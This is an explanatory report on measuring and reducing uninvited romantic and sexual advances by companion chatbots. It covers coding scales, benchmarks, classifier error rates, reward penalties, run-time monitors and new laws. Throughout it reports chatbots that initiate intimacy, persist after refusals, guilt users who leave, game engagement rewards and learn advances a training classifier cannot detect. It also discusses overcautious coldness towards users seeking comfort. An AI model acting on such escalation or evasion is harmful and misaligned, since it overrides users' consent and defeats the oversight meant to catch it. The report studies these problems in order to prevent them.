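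## Detecting and measuring unprompted escalation

User reports, company experiments and laboratory studies do not show how often a chatbot makes an advance that the user did not invite. To measure this, researchers have to compare each of the chatbot's messages with what the user has invited up to that point. No published test appears to do this for intimacy, but existing studies provide most of what such a test would need.

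### A scale of intimacy for both speakers

Moore and colleagues analysed the chats of people who had experienced delusions, using matching labels for the chatbot and the user. One pair of labels marked romantic interest, and another marked messages that stressed a friendship or partnership. Matching labels let researchers see whether the chatbot or the user expressed these first. But a yes-or-no label for romance can't distinguish a pet name from a sexual proposal, so a scale with several levels would measure escalation better.

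| Level | What the message contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | Information, tasks or small talk |
| 1 | Ordinary friendliness, such as sympathy or a compliment |
| 2 | A claim to a special bond, such as having missed the other person |
| 3 | Flirting, a pet name, a declaration of love or a relationship title |
| 4 | Romantic touch or a sexual suggestion |
| 5 | Explicit sexual content |

Clingy messages need a separate label, because "You're leaving already?" puts pressure on the user without being especially intimate.

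The person coding the conversation also tracks the invited level, the highest level the user has invited so far. Any chatbot message above it is an unprompted escalation. The rates below count only escalations at level 3 or higher, called advances here. The invited level starts at 1 if the user chose a "friend" and at 3 if they chose a romantic partner. It rises when the user writes something more intimate or agrees to a suggestion, doesn't rise when the user ignores an advance, and returns to 1 when the user refuses.

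The table codes an invented conversation on an app set to "friend".

| Message | What happens | Level | Invited level | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user says she is worn out after a long shift | 0 | 1 | |
| 2 | The chatbot sympathises and asks what went wrong | 1 | 1 | |
| 3 | She describes a quarrel with her manager | 0 | 1 | |
| 4 | The chatbot calls her "darling" and says it loves her | 3 | 1 | Advance |
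| 5 | She says she only wants to be friends | 0 | 1 | Refusal |
| 6 | The chatbot apologises and returns to the quarrel | 1 | 1 | |
| 7 | She asks for help with an email to the manager | 0 | 1 | |
| 8 | The chatbot drafts it and kisses her for luck | 4 | 1 | Advance after refusal |
| 9 | She laughs and asks for another kiss | 4 | 4 | Invitation |
| 10 | The chatbot kisses her again | 4 | 4 | |

The chatbot made the first advance, and it made another advance two replies after the refusal. Messages 8 and 10 both contain a kiss, so a filter that read each message separately could not tell which kiss was invited.

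### Calculating the two rates

The initiation rate is the number of conversations in which the chatbot makes the first advance, divided by all conversations that start with an invited level below 3. Suppose that in 100 such conversations, the user flirts first in 40, the chatbot makes the first advance in six, and neither does in 54. The initiation rate is 6%, but it is 10% among the 60 conversations in which the user didn't go first. Publishing both figures would reveal when an app has a low initiation rate only because its users often flirt first, which gives the chatbot fewer chances to initiate.

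Longer conversations give a chatbot more chances to escalate, so a fair comparison between two apps would cover the same number of replies in each conversation, such as the first 20.

The persistence rate is the share of refusals after which the chatbot makes another advance within a set number of replies. With a window of five replies, the example above counts as one refusal and one case of persistence. The window closes early if the user invites intimacy again.

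Users who leave after refusing an advance make it harder to measure how often a chatbot tries again. Suppose that after 100 refusals, the chatbot makes another advance within five replies in 30 cases, sends five replies without one in 40, and loses the user before either happens in the other 30. The observed rate is 30%, but it could have been between 30% and 60% if everyone had stayed. An app that drives away users who refuse would therefore look better than it is unless its owner also reported how many left.

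### Tests that start with the user's feelings

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, built a test of companionship behaviour from 53 detailed posts on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. They identified 31 behaviours, such as naming the chatbot, expressing love for it or preferring it to people. Three language models each wrote four prompts for every behaviour, and the researchers dropped one weak set of four, leaving 368 prompts.

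Four models answered each prompt, and a fifth, Qwen-3, rated the replies. Four of its labels covered behavior that encourages companionship, such as excessive agreement, human-like claims and attempts to keep the user talking. Another four covered behavior that sets boundaries, such as referring the user to other people. All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Gemma-3 encouraged it the most and Phi-4 the least. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when the prompt concerned a relationship, but it set few boundaries when users described their own vulnerabilities.

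INTIMA can't measure whether a chatbot initiates intimacy because each test consists of one emotional message from the user and one reply. A chatbot that returns a user's declaration of love is following the user's lead. A chatbot could also decline every such declaration and still flirt with someone who asked for a recipe. INTIMA scores are more useful for judging how a chatbot handles existing attachment. The 100 prompts in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) include consent and boundary violations, but each also covers only one exchange.

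### Tests that last several turns

Google DeepMind's AnthroBench tests for human-like behaviour over five turns. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro play a user in 960 conversations with each of four models. Three judge models, including one of the four being tested, then checked the replies for behaviours such as expressing desires, claiming a body or showing empathy. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first reply, so a single-message test would have missed them.

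Only one of the 14 behaviours is an explicit reference to a relationship with the user, and it covers both friendship and romance. The set-up also makes it harder to observe the chatbot initiating intimacy, because many opening messages ask the chatbot about itself and one scenario has the user explore becoming its friend. The simulated user's instructions also include "Stay in control of the conversation", which leaves the chatbot less room to change the subject to romance. Researchers could reuse the software with more neutral opening messages and a simulated user who lets the chatbot steer the conversation.

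*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the 2026 benchmark that comes closest to measuring unprompted escalation. It pairs 1,300 simulated users with companion characters written to suit them, then runs conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. The 13 harms it tests for include control and manipulation, as well as sexual misconduct, which covers unwanted advances. For each unsafe conversation, a judge model cites the offending replies, so researchers can find the first one, which gives them most of the information they need to count how often the chatbot initiates intimacy.

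Across ten models, the share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% with one turn to 28.1% with seven. The longer conversations failed more often because they contained more replies that could go wrong, so the increase does not mean that the chatbots behaved worse as the conversations went on. In the seven-turn conversations, about 16% of the failures came at the first reply, 40% at the second or third, 28% at the fourth or fifth, and 16% at the last two. These figures imply a risk of roughly 5% at the first reply, 6% at each of the next two and 3% at each of the last two. The risk may have fallen partly because the conversations most likely to fail had already done so.

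However, CompanionSafe's rates don't measure how often chatbots initiate escalation. The simulated user is told which harm is being tested and instructed to press for it, and Liao and colleagues chose the model that played the user partly because it produced the most failures. Their test therefore measures how well a chatbot resists pressure. Measuring initiation requires a user who doesn't press for the harm.

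### Inferring a response policy from transcripts

Real conversations avoid the problems of a scripted user. Chu and colleagues analysed about 47,000 turns from GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika using inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and trains a model to earn it. The inverse method starts with behaviour and works out a reward that would explain it. The audit had five steps:

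1. A language model labelled each user message with one of five states, such as distress or seeking help, and each chatbot reply with one of seven categories, such as advice or a follow-up question.
2. The researchers counted how often each user state followed each combination of state and reply.
3. The software gave every combination a provisional reward and calculated its long-run value, Q, which includes rewards expected later in the conversation.
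4. It turned these values into predicted behaviour, with the probability of a reply proportional to e^Q. A reply whose value is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.
5. It adjusted the rewards until the predicted behaviour matched the transcripts.

The result is a response policy, which gives the probability of each kind of reply to each kind of message. When users described distress with no outside cause, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to give advice, and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, while Character.AI's replies had no dominant type, probably because they came from many characters. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1's probability of asking these users a follow-up question fell by about eight points a week.

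Chu and colleagues call the reward they recover an "effective reward" because it explains how the finished product behaves, not how the company trained it. The transcripts show only the joint effect of training, prompts and filters. If a persona prompt made a chatbot flirt, this method would assign flirting a high reward even if no reward model had scored it highly. The audit can therefore show that a chatbot behaves as if something were rewarded, but not whether a company gamed its own metric.

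The audit also can't detect advances as it stands. Its seven reply categories are boundaries or referral, caring, practical support, follow-up questions, emotional validation, agreement with beliefs, and "other". None covers romance or sex, and 46% of the chatbots' turns fell under "other". The researchers had removed conversations that were too short or consisted of role-play unconnected to the user's real identity, which left 145 of the 553 transcripts donated by Replika and Character.AI users. This filtering suits a study of distress, but it probably removed many of the advances.

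Adding a reply category for advances and user states for flirting and refusal would fix part of this. The probability of an advance right after a refusal would then be a persistence rate with a window of one reply. A longer window would need a model with more memory, because this one uses only the user's latest message. Simple counting may be enough, since plain frequencies predicted replies in held-out conversations about as well overall as the inferred policy did, although the policy did better for rare user states.

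### OpenAI's classifiers of emotional cues

Companies can search far more conversations than outside researchers can. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran about 36 million automated checks on more than 3 million conversations. In each check, a language model answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to a short question about a message, such as whether the assistant used a pet name.

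Several of the 25 classifiers suit the scale above. One flags clingy or needy demands by the assistant, another flags statements of what the assistant wants the user to do, and a third flags relationship titles such as "girlfriend". The third covers both asking for a title and accepting one, so it would need to be split to show who introduced the title.

To save computing time, the system first checks whether the conversation as a whole suggests loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence. If it finds none of these themes, it skips the related detailed checks and records their answers as "no". This is sensible for studying emotional use, but it could miss the most clearly unprompted advances. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees was using an assistant for an essay when it thanked its "human partner", and the first check could easily have classed that conversation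 as unemotional. OpenAI's second set, with 53 classifiers, doesn't have this first check. The company has published the prompts for both sets.

The study also shows how a company can protect privacy while searching its logs. Nobody read the ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers kept only the labels. But this meant nobody could check whether a flagged "darling" came from the assistant or from a story it was helping to write. The classifier had instructions to ignore fiction the user had asked for, but the researchers accept that it will sometimes make mistakes.

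One compromise is to measure a classifier's accuracy on chats users have donated, then run the classifier on private logs and publish only the totals. Accuracy may be lower on the private logs, because people are probably less willing to donate their most intimate conversations.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when unprompted advances are rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 chatbot turns contain an advance, and the classifier catches 90% of those turns (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the others (its specificity). It would flag 180 turns correctly and 490 wrongly.

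| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No advance | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags are right, or 27%. A company that published the share of flagged turns would report 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. If it knows the classifier's accuracy, it can correct the figure:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

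The corrected rate is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02, or 2%. But this estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If it were 94% instead of 95%, the same 670 flags would imply a true rate of only 0.8%. It is safer to have people read a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged turns, with the users' consent.

False alarms distort initiation rates even more, because one mistaken flag can change the result for a whole conversation. With 50 chatbot replies and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, about 92% of conversations without any advances would contain at least one flag (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Phang and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to calculate the probability that a random sample of K messages includes a flagged one. If two of 100 messages are flagged and K is 10, the conversation scores 0.19 instead of 1. This makes long and short conversations easier to compare,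 but it doesn't remove the false alarms.

Real classifiers may do worse than the one in the example. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 language models on 2,123 Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. Individual models wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the 465 harmless conversations. GPT-4o, the most accurate model overall, wrongly flagged 25%. At that rate, the classifier in the example would raise 2,450 false alarms, and only 7% of its flags would be right.

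These error rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary chats. Ren and colleagues included a conversation only if at least four of six models had first flagged it as unsafe, so even the harmless ones were hard to judge. The models also had to check for eight kinds of harm, which gave them more chances to make mistakes than checking for advances alone.

High accuracy on sexual content can also mislead, because a classifier could score perfectly without being able to tell unwanted advances from sexual conversations that the user enjoyed. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled a conversation as sexual behaviour in this test, it was right 98% of the time, but the label covers both.

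Liao and colleagues' method of training a classifier could help detect unprompted escalation. They cut each unsafe conversation just before the first harmful reply to make a safe example, and just after it to make an unsafe one. The two examples differ by one exchange, so the classifier has to learn what changed. The same method could produce pairs in which the chatbot describes the same kiss, but the user invited it in only one.

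### Role-play and changing consent

The invited level is hardest to judge in role-play, where a "no" can come from the character or from the user. Someone writing a slow romance may have their heroine refuse the hero and expect him to try again. Another user may have her refuse because they want the advances to stop without spoiling the scene. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes Character.AI users who, when a chatbot crossed a boundary, corrected it without breaking their immersion in the story.

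Researchers should therefore always count a refusal made outside the story. They should also count refusals within the story, unless the user had set up a plot in which the character persists. The two kinds should be reported separately. The best evidence is the user's own view. In a study with consenting participants, the app could pause after a possible refusal and ask the user whether they want the romance to continue, though asking could change what happens next.

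Settings can be ambiguous as well. Kieserman and colleagues describe a Character.AI scenario that states only the characters' sexuality and that the user is rooming with them. It suggests intimacy without stating it, and the researchers cautiously did not label it intimate. Two reasonable coders could give it different starting levels. When coders disagree, researchers can calculate the initiation rate under both readings and publish the range.

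Whether consent carries over between sessions also depends on what the user agreed to. If a user agreed to a relationship yesterday, "good morning, love" is not an escalation today. But agreement to one sexual scene doesn't cover another a week later. A workable rule is that an invitation at level 3 lasts until the user withdraws it, while one at level 4 or 5 ends with the scene. The coder needs the earlier sessions to apply this rule, and with only a screenshot or a single chat, should mark the invited level as unknown rather than assume the chatbot went first.

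### Simulated users who can refuse

Simulated conversations are cheap and don't expose anyone's private life, but researchers can't calculate a persistence rate if the simulated user never refuses. Language models tend to be agreeable in this role, so Ibrahim and colleagues had to instruct theirs not to flatter the chatbot or agree with it too much. Other tests give the simulated user a goal. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), simulated users with mental health vulnerabilities steer the conversation towards a set intent.

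A test of unprompted escalation needs simulated users with no romantic aim. They should talk about ordinary things, refuse the chatbot's first advance and then return to what they were talking about. The wording of the refusal should vary, since a chatbot might obey "stop" but ignore "I'd rather talk about work". Some simulated users should leave the conversation after a second advance, as many real people would.

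A simulated user may not behave like a real one. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, human raters gave the simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.47 for the chatbots it talked to. Those ratings measured how human its messages seemed, not whether it would flirt, hesitate or refuse as often as real users do. Researchers could check this by comparing simulated conversations with ones donated by real users of the same app.

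### A comparison that could identify the cause

A high initiation rate would show that a chatbot makes uninvited advances, but not why. To find the cause, researchers would send the same opening messages and scripted refusals to versions of the chatbot that differ in one respect at a time.

| What changes | What stays the same | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The original language model, or the same model fine-tuned on role-play | Neutral persona, no preference tuning | Imitation |
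| A reward for any further message, or one that counts refusals against the reply | Starting model and persona | Gaming a proxy |
| A neutral or a romantic persona prompt | Trained model | Instruction |
| A free or a paid account | The rest of the live app | Sales motive |

Because these causes can combine, researchers should test each model with both personas. Testing four models (the original, the fine-tuned one and two versions trained on different rewards) would make eight combinations. Each combination would need about 370 conversations to tell a 2% initiation rate from a 6% one. That makes 2,960 conversations in total, fewer than the 3,840 that Ibrahim and colleagues ran. Training would cost more than testing, especially because researchers should train several models on each reward, in case two models differ by chance.

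The persistence rate needs a different approach because a chatbot that rarely makes advances is rarely refused. At an initiation rate of 6%, 370 conversations would produce only about 22 first refusals, too few for a precise estimate. Researchers could instead write an advance and a refusal into the conversation history and have every version continue from there, so that all versions are tested on the same number of refusals. The drawback is that the history would contain an advance that some versions would never have made, and models tend to copy earlier turns.

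Companies could also test the reward model directly by giving it pairs of replies that differ only in whether they contain an advance, some after the user has invited one and others after the user has refused. If the model scored the advance higher even after a refusal, and chatbots trained with it became more persistent, that would be strong evidence of specification gaming. If it scored the advance lower but training still made advances more common, the advances would more likely be a side effect of something else the model rewarded, such as warmth.

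## Training and design measures against unprompted escalation

A company can act against unprompted escalation when it labels its data, sets the reward, trains the model, designs the app, or supervises the chatbot in use. Measures at these stages address different causes, so a company that doesn't know why its chatbot makes advances will probably need several. Nobody appears to have published a test that counts advances before and after any of these measures, so most of the evidence comes from related problems such as emotional reliance.

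### Labels that count refusals

If a chatbot is gaming a continuation label, the easiest remedy is to count refusals as failures. In the earlier example of 100 users, Chai's label scored an advance at 80% and a neutral reply at 70%, although 50 users answered the advance with "stop" and only 30 welcomed it. Counting the refusals as failures lowers the advance's score to 30%.

In this example, the software only has to catch more than ten of the 50 refusals for the advance to score below the neutral reply. A company could also count regenerated replies as failures, as Chai did with one of its labels, or count attempts to change the subject, as Slingshot did for Ash. Retention rose in both companies' tests, which suggests that a company can count objections without losing users.

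The corrected label fails when enough users welcome advances. If 75 of the 100 users welcome the advance, 20 refuse and five leave, the advance scores 75% even if every label is correct. The reward model would still score it above the neutral reply, although a quarter of the users did not want it. The label also misses users who go along reluctantly.

Asking users later whether they were glad they had a conversation would catch some of these cases and avoid the inflated early ratings that warm chatbots received in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Warmth did not raise ratings of helpfulness in that trial, so later answers about whether the chatbot helped may be less distorted by affection than answers about enjoyment.

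A delayed survey has to include people who have left the app, or it will miss those who left because of the advances. Some dependent users will also say they were glad of the advances. Because the answers would arrive slowly and in small numbers, a company could use them mainly to check its faster labels, by looking for exchanges that scored well at the time but that users later regretted.

### A penalty for uninvited advances

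When many users welcome advances, a company can protect the others by making an uninvited advance cost more than it earns:

total reward = r − c × e

Here r is the reward model's score, c is the size of the penalty, and e is 1 if the reply contains an advance beyond the level the user has invited and 0 otherwise. The penalty discourages such advances whether the model learned them by gaming a proxy or by imitation.

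If the penalty for uninvited advances is too small, it only slows their growth. Suppose 5% of a model's replies contain an uninvited advance before training, and the reward model scores these replies two points higher than ordinary ones. Reinforcement learning usually also penalizes the model for drifting from its original version. If that separate penalty has a weight of 1, training to completion multiplies the odds of an advance by e^(2 − c), where c is the penalty for an advance in points and e is about 2.718.

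| Penalty c | Net reward for an advance | Replies with an uninvited advance after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | 28% |
| 1.5 | +0.5 | 8% |
| 2 | 0 | 5% |
| 4 | −2 | 0.7% |

With a penalty of 1.5, the rate of advances is 8%, down from 28% without the penalty but still higher than before training. A company that compared only the penalised and unpenalised models might think it had solved the problem.

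A larger penalty can't make up for a classifier that misses some kinds of advance. Suppose it detects open flirting, which makes up 3% of the original replies, but not lingering compliments, which make up 2%. With a penalty of 4, open flirting falls to about 0.4% of replies, while lingering compliments rise to 13%. Doubling the penalty barely changes the share of lingering compliments, because the penalty never applies to them.

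Instead of guessing the right penalty, a company can set a limit on the rate of advances and adjust the penalty after each round of training:

new penalty = old penalty + step × (measured rate − limit)

The penalty never goes below zero. With a limit of 0.5%, a measured rate of 3% and a step of 20, each round adds 0.5 to the penalty. A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies would measure a rate of about 5% even if the model never made an advance. The penalty would then keep rising and could train the model to avoid ordinary friendliness. The company therefore has to correct the measured rate for false alarms before updating the penalty.

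A chatbot can also stay within an overall limit while concentrating its advances on a few people. If 2% of users receive 2% of the replies, a limit of 0.5% would allow advances in a quarter of the replies to that group. Williams and colleagues showed that training can produce such targeting. A separate limit for replies that follow a refusal would help, and the company could reasonably set that limit at zero.

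### Training the model to accept a refusal

A company can also train the model on pairs of replies in which the better one shows what to do instead of escalating. In one pair, the user says she would rather stay friends. The better reply agrees and goes back to talking about her day at work, while the worse one apologises and adds that the chatbot can't help its feelings. In another, she says good night, and the better reply wishes her good night without asking why she is leaving so soon.

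These pairs most directly target persistence that the model has learned from romantic fiction. The two replies in each pair should be equally warm, or the model may learn to be cold rather than to accept a refusal. The data should also include conversations in which the user has invited romance and the better reply accepts.

Companies can produce such pairs without reading private chats. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude uses a document describing how it should behave to generate training data, including relevant conversations, suitable replies and rankings of possible replies. A similar process could produce thousands of differently worded refusals, though a model that misunderstands hints would pass its mistakes on to the next model.

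Good examples may not be enough if training still rewards advances. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, adding safety data to each round of training had little effect on the harmful behaviour that users rewarded in therapy chats. A company should therefore correct its labels and reward as well.

Developers could also steer the model towards less relationship-seeking behaviour. People may get used to a less affectionate chatbot. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, participants given the cold settings began to do so within a month.

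But steering would also make the chatbot colder towards users who want romance. A company could limit this side effect by steering the model only for users who have refused an advance.

### Settings, memory and payment

Product design can address advances that come from instructions or a sales motive. It can also limit the effects of a model's learned habits.

The most basic measure is to keep romance off until the user turns it on. Replika users reported advances on the "friend" and "brother" settings, so the choice has to control which instructions the model receives and which draft replies the software can send, not just a label in the app. On an app where users write the characters, it should also override a creator's instruction to flirt. Users should turn romance on in the settings menu rather than in the chat, because a companion that asks "shall we be more than friends?" is already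 making an advance.

Chen and Hiniker describe how the dating app Bumble automatically blurs nude images sent in chats and lets the recipient choose whether to view, block or report them. Bumble introduced this in response to British rules against unsolicited nudes. Replika's companions also sent blurred pictures, but Replika used the blur to sell subscriptions. Blurring can protect users or put pressure on them, depending on what they have to do to remove it.

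A user's refusal should still apply in later conversations. The app can save "no romance" as a setting and repeat it to the model before every reply, so that it isn't lost when earlier messages are cut or summarized. Removing the refused advance from the chat history would also give the model one less example to copy. If it's unclear whether the user or their character refused, the app can ask once, outside the story.

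A company could reduce the sales motive by not showing subscription offers for the rest of any session in which the chatbot makes an advance. It could also stop counting messages in which the user refuses an advance towards a daily limit. These rules would remove the most direct profit from advances, though the company would still benefit if romance led to longer chats.

Regulators have already acted against a similar practice. Chen and Hiniker describe how Match Group used notifications such as "someone likes you" to bring people back or sell them subscriptions. A permanent order from the Federal Trade Commission restricted the company's deceptive advertising and required clearer disclosures and easier cancellation. A regulator can check a false notification because it is a single event, but it is much harder to write a rule against a companion that keeps someone busy repairing their relationship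 over hundreds of messages.

### Supervising replies at run time

A second model can check each reply as the chatbot produces it. This can catch advances from any cause, but it leaves the cause in place. The best-documented example for companions is SHIELD, a system described in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*. It consists of an ordinary language model with a prompt telling it to look for five concerns:

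- emotional over-attachment, such as claiming to be irreplaceable
- violations of consent or boundaries
- role-play involving abuse, coercion or crime
- manipulation intended to prolong a conversation
- encouragement to withdraw from other people

If SHIELD finds one of these, it issues a warning. The researchers tested it on five models' replies to 100 prompts, ten of which were ordinary technical questions. A psychotherapist on the team judged which replies were inappropriate.

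| Model | Inappropriate replies before SHIELD | Inappropriate replies SHIELD missed | Harmless replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14% | 3% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% | 6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 11% | 5% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10% | 4% | 3% |

The first two columns of figures are shares of all replies. Overall, SHIELD caught 38 of the 64 inappropriate replies (59%) and wrongly flagged 22 of the 433 harmless ones (5%), so more than a third of its warnings were mistaken. With the same error rates, about nine in ten warnings would be mistaken if only 1% of replies were inappropriate.

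The reported reduction counts every flagged reply as a problem solved. The study did not test whether a warning changed how users felt or what the chatbot wrote next. The chatbot's next message matters because a Character.AI character suggested a "private chat" after one of its replies was blocked. SHIELD also received only one exchange, so it couldn't detect whether the user had invited or refused intimacy earlier.

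The choice of supervisor and prompt made a large difference. Llama Guard 4, a model built to detect unsafe content, caught none of the inappropriate replies, which suggests that a standard safety filter can miss emotional manipulation altogether. A minimal prompt that only named the five concerns wrongly flagged fewer harmless replies than the detailed prompt, but it missed more inappropriate ones. These missed replies made up 9% of all replies with the minimal prompt, compared with 5.2% with the detailed one.

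The researchers suggest that regulators could require such systems to cut inappropriate content by at least half while preserving 90% of appropriate replies. Four of the five models would have met that standard. Gemma had the largest reduction but would have failed because SHIELD flagged too many of its harmless replies.

OpenAI tried switching models instead of adding a warning. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explaining that the system may do this when a conversation becomes sensitive or emotional. It decides separately for each message. This avoids interrupting the user, but a sudden change in the companion's manner can be just as noticeable.

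### What developers now specify and measure

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, forbids the assistant from "initiating undue emotional familiarity or proactive flirtation". If a user mentions feeling lonely, the assistant may offer to talk, but it should not tell them how special they are or say it wishes it could hold them.

The rule has the highest level of authority, so users and outside developers are not supposed to be able to override it. An instruction like the one telling Ani to initiate most of the time should therefore have no effect on an OpenAI model. Another rule at the same level prohibits the model from pursuing revenue or upselling as a goal.

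OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". If one of the company's models learned to flirt because flirting prolonged conversations, that would be specification gaming, since the behaviour would miss the company's stated aim.

Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec* and that training can accidentally teach them to break it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against written rules. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's rules. Both models are old, and these averages cover many subjects besides intimacy.

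OpenAI has published more about its results on emotional reliance than companion companies have. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5 released that October. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the models' answers.

| Measure of emotional reliance | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|
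| Replies in ChatGPT traffic that did not fully meet the guidelines | August version of GPT-5 | About 80% fewer |
| Replies that met the guidelines in over 1,000 difficult conversations | August version of GPT-5 | From 50% to 97% |
| Replies that clinicians judged undesirable | GPT-4o | 42% fewer |

OpenAI's results are good evidence that a company can substantially change how a model handles users' attachment. They are weaker evidence about unprompted escalation, because the measures focus on users who already show signs of reliance and OpenAI did not separately report advances made by the model. The company estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment.

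The rise from 50% to 97% probably also exaggerates the improvement in ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the test around cases its existing models handled badly, and another language model graded the answers. The clinicians found a smaller improvement, though they compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than the August version. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

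In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic says it wants people to return to Claude because Claude is of real value to them, as a trusted friend would be, and not because they feel compelled to. Anthropic uses the document in training but warns that Claude may not always live up to it. The company's announcement gives no figures on engagement or emotional reliance.

Companion chatbot companies have mostly published rules and descriptions of features. Replika has explained its message filters and relationship settings, Character.AI has stopped open-ended chats for under-18s, and Meta has blocked romantic conversations with teenagers. None of the three appears to have published an initiation or persistence rate, so outsiders can't tell how well these measures work for the users who remain.

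### Legal duties on companion design

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, mainly requires companies to give users information. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) explains that companies must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and must remind known minors every three hours to take a break. The California law lacks the stronger rules on manipulative engagement that Washington and Oregon passed in 2026. Both states' laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

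The newer laws come much closer to regulating unprompted escalation, but only for minors. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), in the version passed by the House, requires reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from building romantic bonds with minors, simulating distress when a minor wants to leave, or presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship. According to Mayer Brown, Oregon bars companion chatbots from simulating romantic interest in, or emotional dependence on, a user the company has reason to believe is a minor. Users who suffer an injury can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

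The Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* restricts rewards and affirmations given "with the purpose of" prolonging use. If a chatbot learned this behaviour without anyone intending it, a company could argue that the behaviour had no such purpose. The law's rule against guilt-inducing messages after a goodbye has no similar condition, so it should apply whether the messages came from a script, a persona prompt or training.

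Which chatbots the laws cover also matters. In a survey of 2,028 British adults by Kirk and colleagues, a third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year. Of these, 68% had used general assistants and only 5% dedicated companion apps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes California's and Washington's definitions as broad and based on what a chatbot can do, and Oregon's as narrower and based on how a chatbot behaves. The protections for minors also depend on knowing users' ages. Linthicum favours checking age on the device but acknowledges that no trusted third-party system can yet do this at scale.

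### Objections to restricting escalation

One objection is that these measures will make chatbots cold towards people who need comfort. The LessWrong post *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes an instruction for Claude to be especially careful not to let users become emotionally attached. A reader replied that this could be especially bad for people who have no other relationships. OpenAI's test of emotional reliance wouldn't reveal this coldness, because it checks only for disallowed replies, so a chatbot that rejected all affection could get a perfect score.

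The solution is to measure both uninvited advances and wrongful refusals. For every test in which the chatbot should not start a romance, researchers can include one in which a user asks for comfort or returns to a relationship they have already agreed to. A company should publish how often the chatbot turns these users away alongside how often it starts a romance uninvited. A rule against uninvited advances is also much narrower than a rule against attachment, and it still allows the chatbot to be sympathetic.

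Some adults want intimacy and don't want a company to decide what is good for them. Participants in the workshop behind Linthicum's report disagreed about how far to restrict adults' erotic role-play and where protection becomes paternalism. An opt-in setting for intimacy avoids most of this conflict. It could also let users give the companion permission to initiate intimacy, so that advances within that permission would be invited.

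Two of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees welcomed a romance that an assistant had started, and they might never have looked for a setting that allowed it. But the company can only guess which users would welcome this, and when it guesses wrong, users receive unwanted advances. Missing a romance they would have enjoyed seems to harm users less than repeatedly having to refuse sexual advances.

Sudden changes can also hurt people who are already attached. Many Replika users were distressed when the app removed erotic role-play in 2023, and Turley explained ChatGPT's switching after what he called "strong reactions" from users. Companies can reduce this harm by announcing changes early, leaving alone the relationships that users invited, and reducing a model's warmth in small steps over several weeks, which steering makes fairly easy. But they should immediately stop advances that follow a refusal,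 since the user has already asked for that change.

A model trained against a classifier may learn to make advances that the classifier can't recognise. Lingering compliments became more common this way in the penalty example, and so did evasive replies in Williams and colleagues' booking simulation.

A company can check for this by running a second classifier that it never uses in training and by having people read a random sample of chats from consenting users. If the training classifier finds 90% fewer advances but the readers find only 20% fewer, the model has mostly learned to avoid detection. The company must still keep the second classifier out of the reward, because otherwise it would no longer be an independent check.
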